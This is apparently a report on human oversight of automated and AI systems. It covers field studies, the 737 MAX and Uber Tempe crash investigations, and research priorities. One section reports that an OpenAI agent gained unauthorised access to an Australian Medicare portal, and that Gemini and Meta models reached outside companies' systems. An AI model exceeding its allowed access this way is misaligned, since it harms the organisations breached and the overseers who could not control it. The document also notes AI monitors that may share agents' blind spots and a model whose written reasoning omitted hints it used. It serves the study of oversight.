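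The assistant checked what the clinician entered during a visit and marked it green, yellow or red. Green meant that it had found no problem, and red meant a serious concern that the clinician had to look at. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. These are relative reductions, so if 100 of every 1,000 visits had contained a diagnostic error, the assistant would have prevented 16 of them.

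Clinicians initially left many of the assistant's red warnings unresolved, so installing it was not enough to produce the benefit. Penda then appointed some of their colleagues to promote the assistant, showed clinicians how they themselves were using it and encouraged them to respond to the warnings. An experiment in which a researcher sits beside each participant can't show how much of this support an organisation will need.

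The doctors who looked for errors saw only the written record. An assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was, although better notes are useful in themselves. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a study needs very many patients to detect a difference in recovery.

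### Call screeners who departed from wrong scores

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so some families had the wrong score.

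In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Those decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, which shows that screeners used it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging evidence for human review, since the errors were real and nobody had told the screeners to look for them.

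In this study, a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. A family's record might look harmless while the faulty score was high, and a screener could notice the mismatch. A correctly calculated score that is still a bad prediction is harder to recognise, and the study doesn't show that screeners can recognise one. The records also can't show what made screeners doubt the scores.

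Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed Allegheny's screeners for the 2022 paper *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The screeners relied on details the model did not have, such as what the caller had told them. They also said organisational pressure affected how they used the score. A screener may follow a score she doubts if her manager tracks how often she departs from the tool.

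### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Studies of working clinics can also follow people for longer than an afternoon's experiment. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software after getting used to it.

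One study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If exposure to AI caused the drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

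The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. The doctors may also have been busier. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI over the same six months, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in that period.

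Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill in Bainbridge's sense. All of them were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively when it was off. Regular sessions without AI might correct this habit quickly, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by showing doctors still images of adenomas. Doctors who recognised them as well as before but missed them during live examinations would probably have a problem with how they searched.

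### Twice as much code and the same amount of commented review

Software companies keep unusually complete records of people checking other people's work. Developers submit each proposed change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

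| Measure | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

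Developers submitted 2.09 times as many requests as before. If each developer's review time had stayed the same, each request would have received about 48% of its former time (1/2.09). The typical request was also longer, so review time per line would have fallen to about 27% of its former level. The company eased this pressure by letting more requests through without human review. If people reviewed only 68% of requests, each of those could have about 63% of its former review time.

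These percentages imply that the number of requests that no human reviewed rose from about 2 to about 14 a month per developer. The number with a written comment from a reviewer hardly changed, going from about 8 to about 9, although the total number of requests per developer doubled. The other human reviews were approvals without comment. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add, but the records can't show how many.

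He and colleagues also measured the load on reviewers directly. The number of requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. They describe the share of requests that the company merged as essentially flat, but the share it didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, a large increase in rejected or abandoned work. The share of merged changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear and code that becomes hard to maintain.

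AI probably did not cause the entire increase in output. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and requests were rising across the company anyway. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use had raised output to 1.46 times its former level by April 2026. Stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The reviewers faced the same problem whatever had caused the extra requests.

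The researchers also compared AI-written requests with others that the same person submitted in the same month. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Human review became thinner for all requests, and reviewers therefore did not seem to treat AI code more casually than other code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports results consistent with this from a broader set of records, covering software projects at 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, both for requests with detectable AI use and for those without. People were less likely to review requests with detectable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But that gap disappeared when the results were weighted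 by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people accounted for it.

A hospital could miss the same effect if it compared the agent's orders with those doctors write themselves. Both might get equally careful checks on any given day, even though the agent's extra orders left less time to check each one.

### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Records of use can't show what it is like to spend months checking an AI system. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

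The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. For most of the term they had none, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. The researchers used them only once to change the assistant. Tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. As the term went on, they brought up the oversight work less and less in their meetings. One said that it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor", because tutors were there to help students.

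In week 9 the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, write to students and receive feedback on their own comments. Choosing conversations made the work less monotonous, and sharing them created what one tutor called "a sense of community". By the second workshop, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher than before, and the other gave the same rating. But the tutors still did not know whether their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that no screen design can give reviewers a sense of purpose if the organisation doesn't act on what they report.

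With eight participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the new features caused the improvement. It also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. Bored reviewers may still be accurate, although the complacency experiments give little reason to expect this.

A shorter study would probably have found a different problem. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. The task put them under the time pressure of oversight but was too short to include the months of repetition.

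Faas and colleagues cite two other long studies that raise similar concerns: a year of research on an AI system in radiation oncology, and interviews with software developers who oversee AI agents. Both mainly describe harm to people's sense of mastery and autonomy. A developer who used to write code and now reads an agent's code all day may produce more but enjoy the job less. Over time, that could affect who stays in the job and how carefully they read the code.

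### What surveys can measure

Surveys show how widely people use AI, which case studies can't. In Google's 2025 survey of software development, which He and colleagues cite, 90% of respondents had adopted AI tools. In a 2026 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day, but neither figure shows whether the tools help.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each of their real tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason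 not to judge a system only by asking its users.

Survey questions can also mean different things to different people. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, according to which security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false. Taken literally, these averages would mean about 762 true alerts a day. If teams skipped alerts at random, they would miss about 510 of the true ones. Few companies can be facing that many attacks, so respondents probably counted many accurate but harmless alerts as true. Vectra AI also sells software for detecting attacks, so it benefits if companies think their current alerts are unmanageable.

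### Changes in work and authority

In several of these workplaces, AI made one task easier, but another task then held up the work. At Duke, the software could calculate a score for every patient each hour, but a nurse still had to reach a doctor by phone. At the software company, writing code became faster and review became the bottleneck. Herrmann notes that handing tasks to AI can create new ones for people. Those tasks may fall to someone who had no say in buying the system and whose workload nobody reconsidered.

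Authority also shifted, sometimes without a formal decision about who should have it. Duke's rapid-response nurses were not authorised to diagnose sepsis, and doctors kept the final decision, but the nurses now influenced which patients the doctors reconsidered and how urgent each case seemed. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the software company began to approve some changes automatically after AI review, which gave the tool part of a decision that had belonged to developers. The tutors, by contrast, were responsible for overseeing the assistant but had no power to correct it.

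People also adapted the systems to their own needs. The tutors had been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels before the researchers gave them an official way to do so. One tutor later used the feature for writing to students in a way the designers had not intended, to comment on specific mistakes by the AI. Conklin and colleagues cite a long study of security analysts who had access to a language model in their daily work. The analysts mostly used it to gather context and make sense of an alert, and seldom to reach a final verdict.

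Such adaptations may be a sign that a system lacks something its users need. Duke's developers learned from the paper form which functions to add to the software. If a hospital banned all unofficial workarounds to standardise the agent's use, it would lose this information. But private channels can expose patients' data, so managers need to find out about workarounds before they decide which to allow.

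### Where field results and experiments disagree

In experiments, doctors and radiologists often followed wrong advice, whereas Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. One reason may be that screeners have spoken to the caller. In most trials with written cases, the doctor and the AI work from the same text, so the doctor has little independent evidence against a plausible mistake. If this explains the difference, an agent that replaces a doctor's conversation with the patient would make its own errors harder to catch, while one that leaves the doctor time for that conversation might make them easier. Researchers could test this by giving the same wrong advice to doctors who have met the patient and to doctors who have only read the notes.

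The Nairobi result also looks better than that of the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses. Doctors in that trial had to decide when to consult the model and what to ask, while the Nairobi assistant checked every visit and interrupted when it found a serious problem. The Nairobi clinics also spent weeks encouraging staff to use it. The clinicians' experience may have mattered too, because people who make more errors have more to gain from a second check.

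Field results may also look better because of which organisations are studied. Duke's system stayed in use, and the company that He and colleagues chose had generous budgets for AI tools, which they say makes their estimates an upper bound. An organisation that abandons a system after a month has less reason to invite researchers in. A designer who reads only published cases may therefore underestimate how often attempts to introduce a system fail.

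Controlled experiments with AI coding tools have often shown larger immediate gains than the software company saw. He and colleagues cite experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. At the company, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing over the following months. The gain was also much larger in newer code than in programs from before 2022, where it was not statistically significant. The small, self-contained tasks used in experiments are more like work on newer code than work on old code. Experiments also end long before the extra requests start to pile up for reviewers.

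## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigations can reconstruct a failure in more detail than most field studies. A company can refuse to let researchers in, but after a fatal accident it usually has to give investigators its records. Investigators may get the machine's data timed to a tenth of a second, the maintenance log and the training files, and they can question everyone from the operator to the managers.

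### What a single case can establish

An investigation can show how several causes combined in one real event. It can also prove a designer's assumption wrong. For example, one well-documented case in which trained people didn't recognise a certain fault is enough to show that they won't always recognise it.

A single case can't show how often something happens, and a set of crashes can't show whether it happens just as often on safe trips. Suppose investigators find that drivers were looking at a phone in 8 of 10 crashes of partly automated cars. If drivers of these cars also look at a phone 80% of the time on safe trips, the crashes give no evidence that phones made any difference. Investigators would need records of safe trips to find out.

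Errors that people catch and correct leave few records. A nurse who spots a wrong order from the ward's AI agent will probably just have it cancelled and carry on. A hospital that studied only its accidents would therefore see errors that staff missed but almost none that they caught.

Investigators also know the outcome of the event they are studying. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. A warning that stands out in the report may have been one of fifty that day. Investigators cannot rerun the event with one cause removed, so claims about what would have prevented it rest on simulation or judgement.

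The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, tries to keep blame out of its work. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that the agency does not assign fault. The law also bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages from the accidents they cover.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

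On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's MCAS software followed a rule that engineers had written. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors of this kind at a time, and the one it used that day read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who could not keep the plane in the air.

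In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors, several of which dated from years before the flight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and use an existing procedure to stop it. It therefore accepted that MCAS relied on one sensor, and left the system out of the pilots' manuals and training.

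Boeing had used a simulator to check its assumption about pilots. But according to a separate NTSB report from 2019, these tests moved the tail without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flight, the fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem to diagnose. Any experiment with a planted failure can have this weakness if the researchers leave out the confusing signals that would accompany the failure.

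The investigators also had a record of a different crew recovering from the same fault in the same plane the evening before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, that crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. In the log they mentioned the speed and altitude warnings but left out the most useful facts, that the column had been shaking and which switches they had used, so the mechanics and the next crew never learned them.

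The first crew had an extra person watching, and two flights are too few to show what most crews would do, so the first crew's success doesn't mean the second should have coped.

In March 2019, MCAS again acted on a wrong sensor reading, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people on board. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond to such a failure. The crew switched off the tail's motor but reported that they could not move the tail by hand. Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS in their final report, while the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the plane. Both sides had the same flight recordings, so they disagreed largely about which causes to emphasise.

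### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The NTSB examined how the software's design, the car's staffing, the monitoring of its operators and the company's safety practices contributed to the crash.

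The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited for one second, a delay Uber had designed because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was still travelling at about 40 mph.

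The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. That left the operator as the only protection if Uber's software failed.

Software that recognises objects usually relies on machine learning, and a wrong classification is a typical error for a learned model. But engineers chose the rules to discard the earlier positions, wait a second and withhold the alert. An organisation that examined only the model would have missed these rules. The ward's agent also has ordinary software around it that determines what the model can read and when a doctor gets a warning.

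Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet for recording and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise used two people at the time. The NTSB concluded that the tablet made recording easier, but that removing the second person gave the driver more to do and took away a backup.

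The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

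A camera had recorded the operator on every trip. Managers said they checked such videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and kept a record of a check only if it found one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Without the total number of checks, it is impossible to calculate a rate or say how unusual this operator's behaviour was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

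Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and monitor the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with where Herzberg crossed the road and the state's insufficient oversight.

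Several tests addressed what could have prevented the crash, and each has limits.

- Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its own braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes would have worked.
- Uber found in a simulation that a later version of its software would have braked in time. Its engineers had revised that version after they knew how this crash happened.
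- A police officer who drove the same car to the site could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. This shows that Herzberg was visible, but not how soon an attentive driver who wasn't expecting her would have reacted.

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be safe, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace. Almost any change that delayed the car by half a second would have saved her, so it is hard to rank the many causes that can easily be found for this crash.

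### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae reanalysed the crash to develop a framework for failures of autonomous systems in general. It has five sources of risk.

| Source of risk | Where it arises | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of the system depend on each other | A wrong classification prevented the software from predicting Herzberg's path, which delayed any response and left everything to the operator |
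| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and safety management | One operator per car and no dedicated safety manager |
| Technological | The abilities and limits of the machine | The one-second wait and the disabled Volvo brakes |
| Epistemic | What people know about the system and what they fail to learn | Operators often met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the software still didn't allow for them |
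| Cultural | Shared values, habits and assumptions | A belief that one person could stay vigilant for hours without much support |

The framework is most useful for showing how the sources reinforced one another. Press reports linked pressure to increase the miles the cars drove themselves with the cut to one operator, and linked a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for passengers with the limits on emergency braking. A hospital could create a similar link if it judged an agent by how rarely it interrupted doctors, because the supplier would then have a reason to suppress uncertain warnings.

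The evidence is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. Macrae used 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB, 7 from Uber and 23 from the press. The technical failures are well documented in the official material, but much of the account of Uber's culture, and of how slowly it learned from near misses, comes from journalists and their sources inside the company. One of them reported that it was days before staff reviewed an incident in which a test car drove on the pavement.

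Macrae calls the framework provisional. He derived it from the Uber crash, so it was bound to fit that crash. Like Leveson's accident model, it still needs a test in which analysts assess organisations before they know which ones have accidents.

### An agent on a government website

Recent incidents with AI agents raise a different problem, because often nobody is watching when the agent acts. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation. It gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

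Neither organisation noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI found it only after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted the company to search its records for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the rest of the timeline in Australian time, based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
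|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as low and takes the portal offline |
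| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

The portal closed 88 days after the agent entered it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the agency took about 5 to respond. A legal reporting deadline that started when the developer discovered the incident could have shortened only the 29 days. For the incident to be found sooner, OpenAI would have had to check its agents' activity earlier, or the agency would have had to detect the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion.

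ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to give people a warning based on partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

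The agency's low rating was reasonable for the data involved, but a rating based only on data may not reflect why an incident matters. An agent had done something nobody asked for, and it might do the same on a more sensitive system. The AI Safety Institute, which existed to deal with such risks, learned of the incident only after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it.

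By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. This count includes only the incidents that the company's search found, so it is not a failure rate. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and something that happens once in 10 million runs will happen about 100 times in a billion. No staff could read that many records, so OpenAI uses AI models for much of the review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Those models may overlook the same things as the agents they check.

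Google and Meta have had similar incidents. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. A Meta model also reached outside companies in tests by the same contractor. Little public information is available about these incidents. They are weaker evidence about the models than two independent cases would be, because one mistake in the contractor's test setup could affect every developer that hired it. Using a contractor also adds another organisation that must notice a problem and report it.

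On 10 November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident, but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders can therefore see what the reviewers recommended but can't check their reasons. The reviewers asked the government to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no reporting rule or start date.

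The reviewers also suggested ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them. The United States has had a confidential reporting system of this kind for aviation since 1976. Such reports still can't show how often near misses happen, because people choose what to report, but they can record the recoveries that accident files leave out.

### Who could have noticed

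Someone could have acted earlier in each case, but few of those people had the necessary information, time and authority all at once.

| Who | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air pilots on the last flight | Several alarms at once and no training on MCAS | Minutes, with a few seconds between nose-down movements | Could switch off the motor |
| Lion Air mechanics the night before | A log that omitted the most important symptoms | Hours | Could keep the plane on the ground |
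| Uber's operator | A clear view of the road, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | About 5 seconds | Could brake or steer |
| Uber's managers | Videos of the operators, which they rarely watched | Months | Could restore the second operator |
| OpenAI | Records of what the agent had done | Weeks before it found the incident, then 29 days before it reported it | Could warn the agency |
| Services Australia | Nothing until an email reached a public inbox | About 5 days from the email to the closure | Could close the portal |

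The people closest to the two crashes had the authority to act but only seconds or minutes to use it. Uber's managers had the relevant videos and months to review them, but no routine required them to do so. OpenAI's records existed from June, but the company searched them only after a different incident. A warning light for the operator would not have fixed either organisation's problem.

Uber made changes of both kinds after the crash. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who had to review the video, so oversight no longer depended on a manager deciding to check.

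### Blame and the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, who also co-wrote the study of Duke's sepsis nurses, argued in a 2019 paper that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, however, absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

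The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her description. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. A prosecutor had decided in 2019 there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

The operator was watching television when her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. But Elish's argument doesn't depend on the operator being innocent. It concerns whether her share of the blame matches her share of the control, and she did not choose the one-second wait, the disabled brakes or the single-person crew. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using phones and retrained nine others, but the problem continued.

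The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash, which makes her the easiest person to blame. Yet it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, including Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal road safety agency. The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash without singling out one probable cause, so readers of their report have less reason to blame the pilots.

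The Medicare incident had no operator who could take the blame. Albanese criticised OpenAI directly, but Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Responsibility can also shift towards the organisation whose system the agent entered. Kwon accepted that OpenAI's response had fallen short, but also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible advice, but they would be paying for a risk that developers created.

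The Australian reviewers asked officials to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their AI models. This would direct blame at an organisation with control over the model. It could also make companies more reluctant to report incidents, which is one reason to protect those that disclose them promptly. Similarly, if a hospital disciplines a doctor for signing one of the agent's wrong orders, her colleagues will have a reason not to report the wrong orders they almost signed.

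## Research objectives where machine learning departs from classical automation

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which built the synthetic pilot for the drone crews, also wanted to know what researchers had yet to find out about working with AI. Its human-performance division asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their report, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), contains 57 research objectives.

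A committee of eleven specialists, chaired by Endsley, wrote it on a nine-month schedule. Its members included Cooke, Chiou and John Lee, who had developed the theory of trust with See. The sponsor asked about command and control, the work of directing military forces, and told the committee to leave out robots and concentrate on people more than on computer science.

The objectives cover team models, team processes, situation awareness, transparency, interaction, trust, bias, training, and development and testing. The committee spread them over a near term (1 to 5 years), a middle term (6 to 10 years) and a far term (11 to 15 years), starting with the most basic and accessible, so the near-term work should finish by about 2027. It did not fully rank the objectives because it considered all of them important.

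The US Navy wanted a shorter list of research priorities. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a panel at the 2024 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a workshop at which 23 scientists and sailors settled on five. They put measures of team effectiveness first, along with testbeds (facilities for experiments), because much of the other research depends on both. Task sharing came next, followed by making AI aware of its human teammates and bringing several disciplines into development teams.

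### Which objectives machine learning makes necessary

The committee drew heavily on forty years of research on automation and added objectives where machine learning raised new problems. Some of its 57 objectives, such as better team training, would be worth pursuing even for a conventional autopilot. The table lists those that matter most for machine-learning systems.

| Difference from classical automation | Related objectives |
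|---|---|
| The system changes after people have learned how it behaves | Explaining what a system has learned and how it has changed; testing systems that evolve |
| Its limits carry no mark | Resolving AI uncertainty; training people to have accurate expectations |
| Its errors look plausible | Detecting and preventing biases that people and AI produce together |
| Its explanations may not reflect the computation | Transparency of machine learning; the link between explanations and trust |
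| One person oversees many agents | Working with systems at several levels of automation; intervening without approving each action |
| Agents act for hours | Moving control between person and machine; keeping a shared picture of the task |
| The team crosses organisational boundaries | Trust in networks with several layers of command; auditing over a system's whole life |
| A test of the model alone misses the people | Testbeds and measures for people and AI together |

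### Systems that change

Endsley's argument implies that after an update, experienced users will keep relying on what they learned about the old version. Researchers need to find out how long this lasts and what would make users notice the change sooner.

A National Academies committee described measuring and reducing drift as an open research question. It found that the US defence department had no system for checking its AI periodically for drift, or for telling operators how well the AI suited the current problem. The committee proposed maintenance crews for AI, like those for aircraft, who would look after the data, check accuracy and decide when to retrain. It also wanted users to test each software update before release, particularly if the update changed what the system displayed or did.

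There is still little evidence about how people cope with such changes. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that many studies of people and agents neglected how teams adapt. An example from the Navy panel suggests that people can also be slow to trust a system after it improves. Service members who received a poorly tested AI prototype distrusted it at once and still made little use of it after two weeks and several software patches.

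A hospital could study this with doctors who had used the agent for three months. They would predict, for a set of patients, whether the agent's summary of each would leave out anything important. The supplier would then update the model. Some doctors would get no notice, some a written notice, and some a notice with ten cases that the two versions handle differently. Both these doctors and doctors new to the agent would then predict the new version's omissions. If the experienced doctors did at least as well as the newcomers, habits formed with the old version would not be making their predictions worse.

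### Limits and errors that are hard to see

The committee used the term "blind spots" for conditions in which an AI system isn't robust. One of its examples was a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light.

People can learn to predict some failures of this kind. Corey Fallon, one of the Navy panellists, describes a test in which a small group studied images that a model had classified correctly and incorrectly. They learned which visual features led to errors, and could then predict how the model would perform. The method requires a set of known errors that share something visible, and the ward agent's errors may not.

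The next study should therefore include limits that nobody has listed. Half of a group of doctors would study examples of the agent's mistakes. All the doctors would then review cases similar to those examples and cases where the agent failed for an unfamiliar reason. If the training helped only with the familiar cases, the trained doctors would have learned to recognise particular mistakes but not gained a general sense of the system's limits. If they did worse than the untrained doctors on the unfamiliar cases, the examples might have led them to assume the agent was reliable in all other cases.

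One research question is which plausible errors a competent reader could notice. The committee warned against treating people as independent judges of an AI's recommendations, because the recommendations influence their decisions. The trials with doctors support this warning but seldom compare types of error. A pharmacist can see a wrong dose on the page, but would have to check another source to find an allergy that the agent left out. A bad inference may also be hard to notice when the facts around it are true.

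To compare these types, researchers could run the agent for some months without showing its output to staff, while specialists collect the mistakes it makes. Doctors would then review the outputs containing those mistakes in a simulated ward. Half would see a list with sources instead of the agent's paragraph, and half of each group would also examine an actor playing the patient. The examination might help doctors notice omissions, and the list might help them notice wrong facts. A hospital would learn from the results which errors each safeguard catches.

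### Explanations and what the model computed

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions they gave language models that write out their reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models, but the experiment showed that a model's stated reasons can omit what changed its answer.

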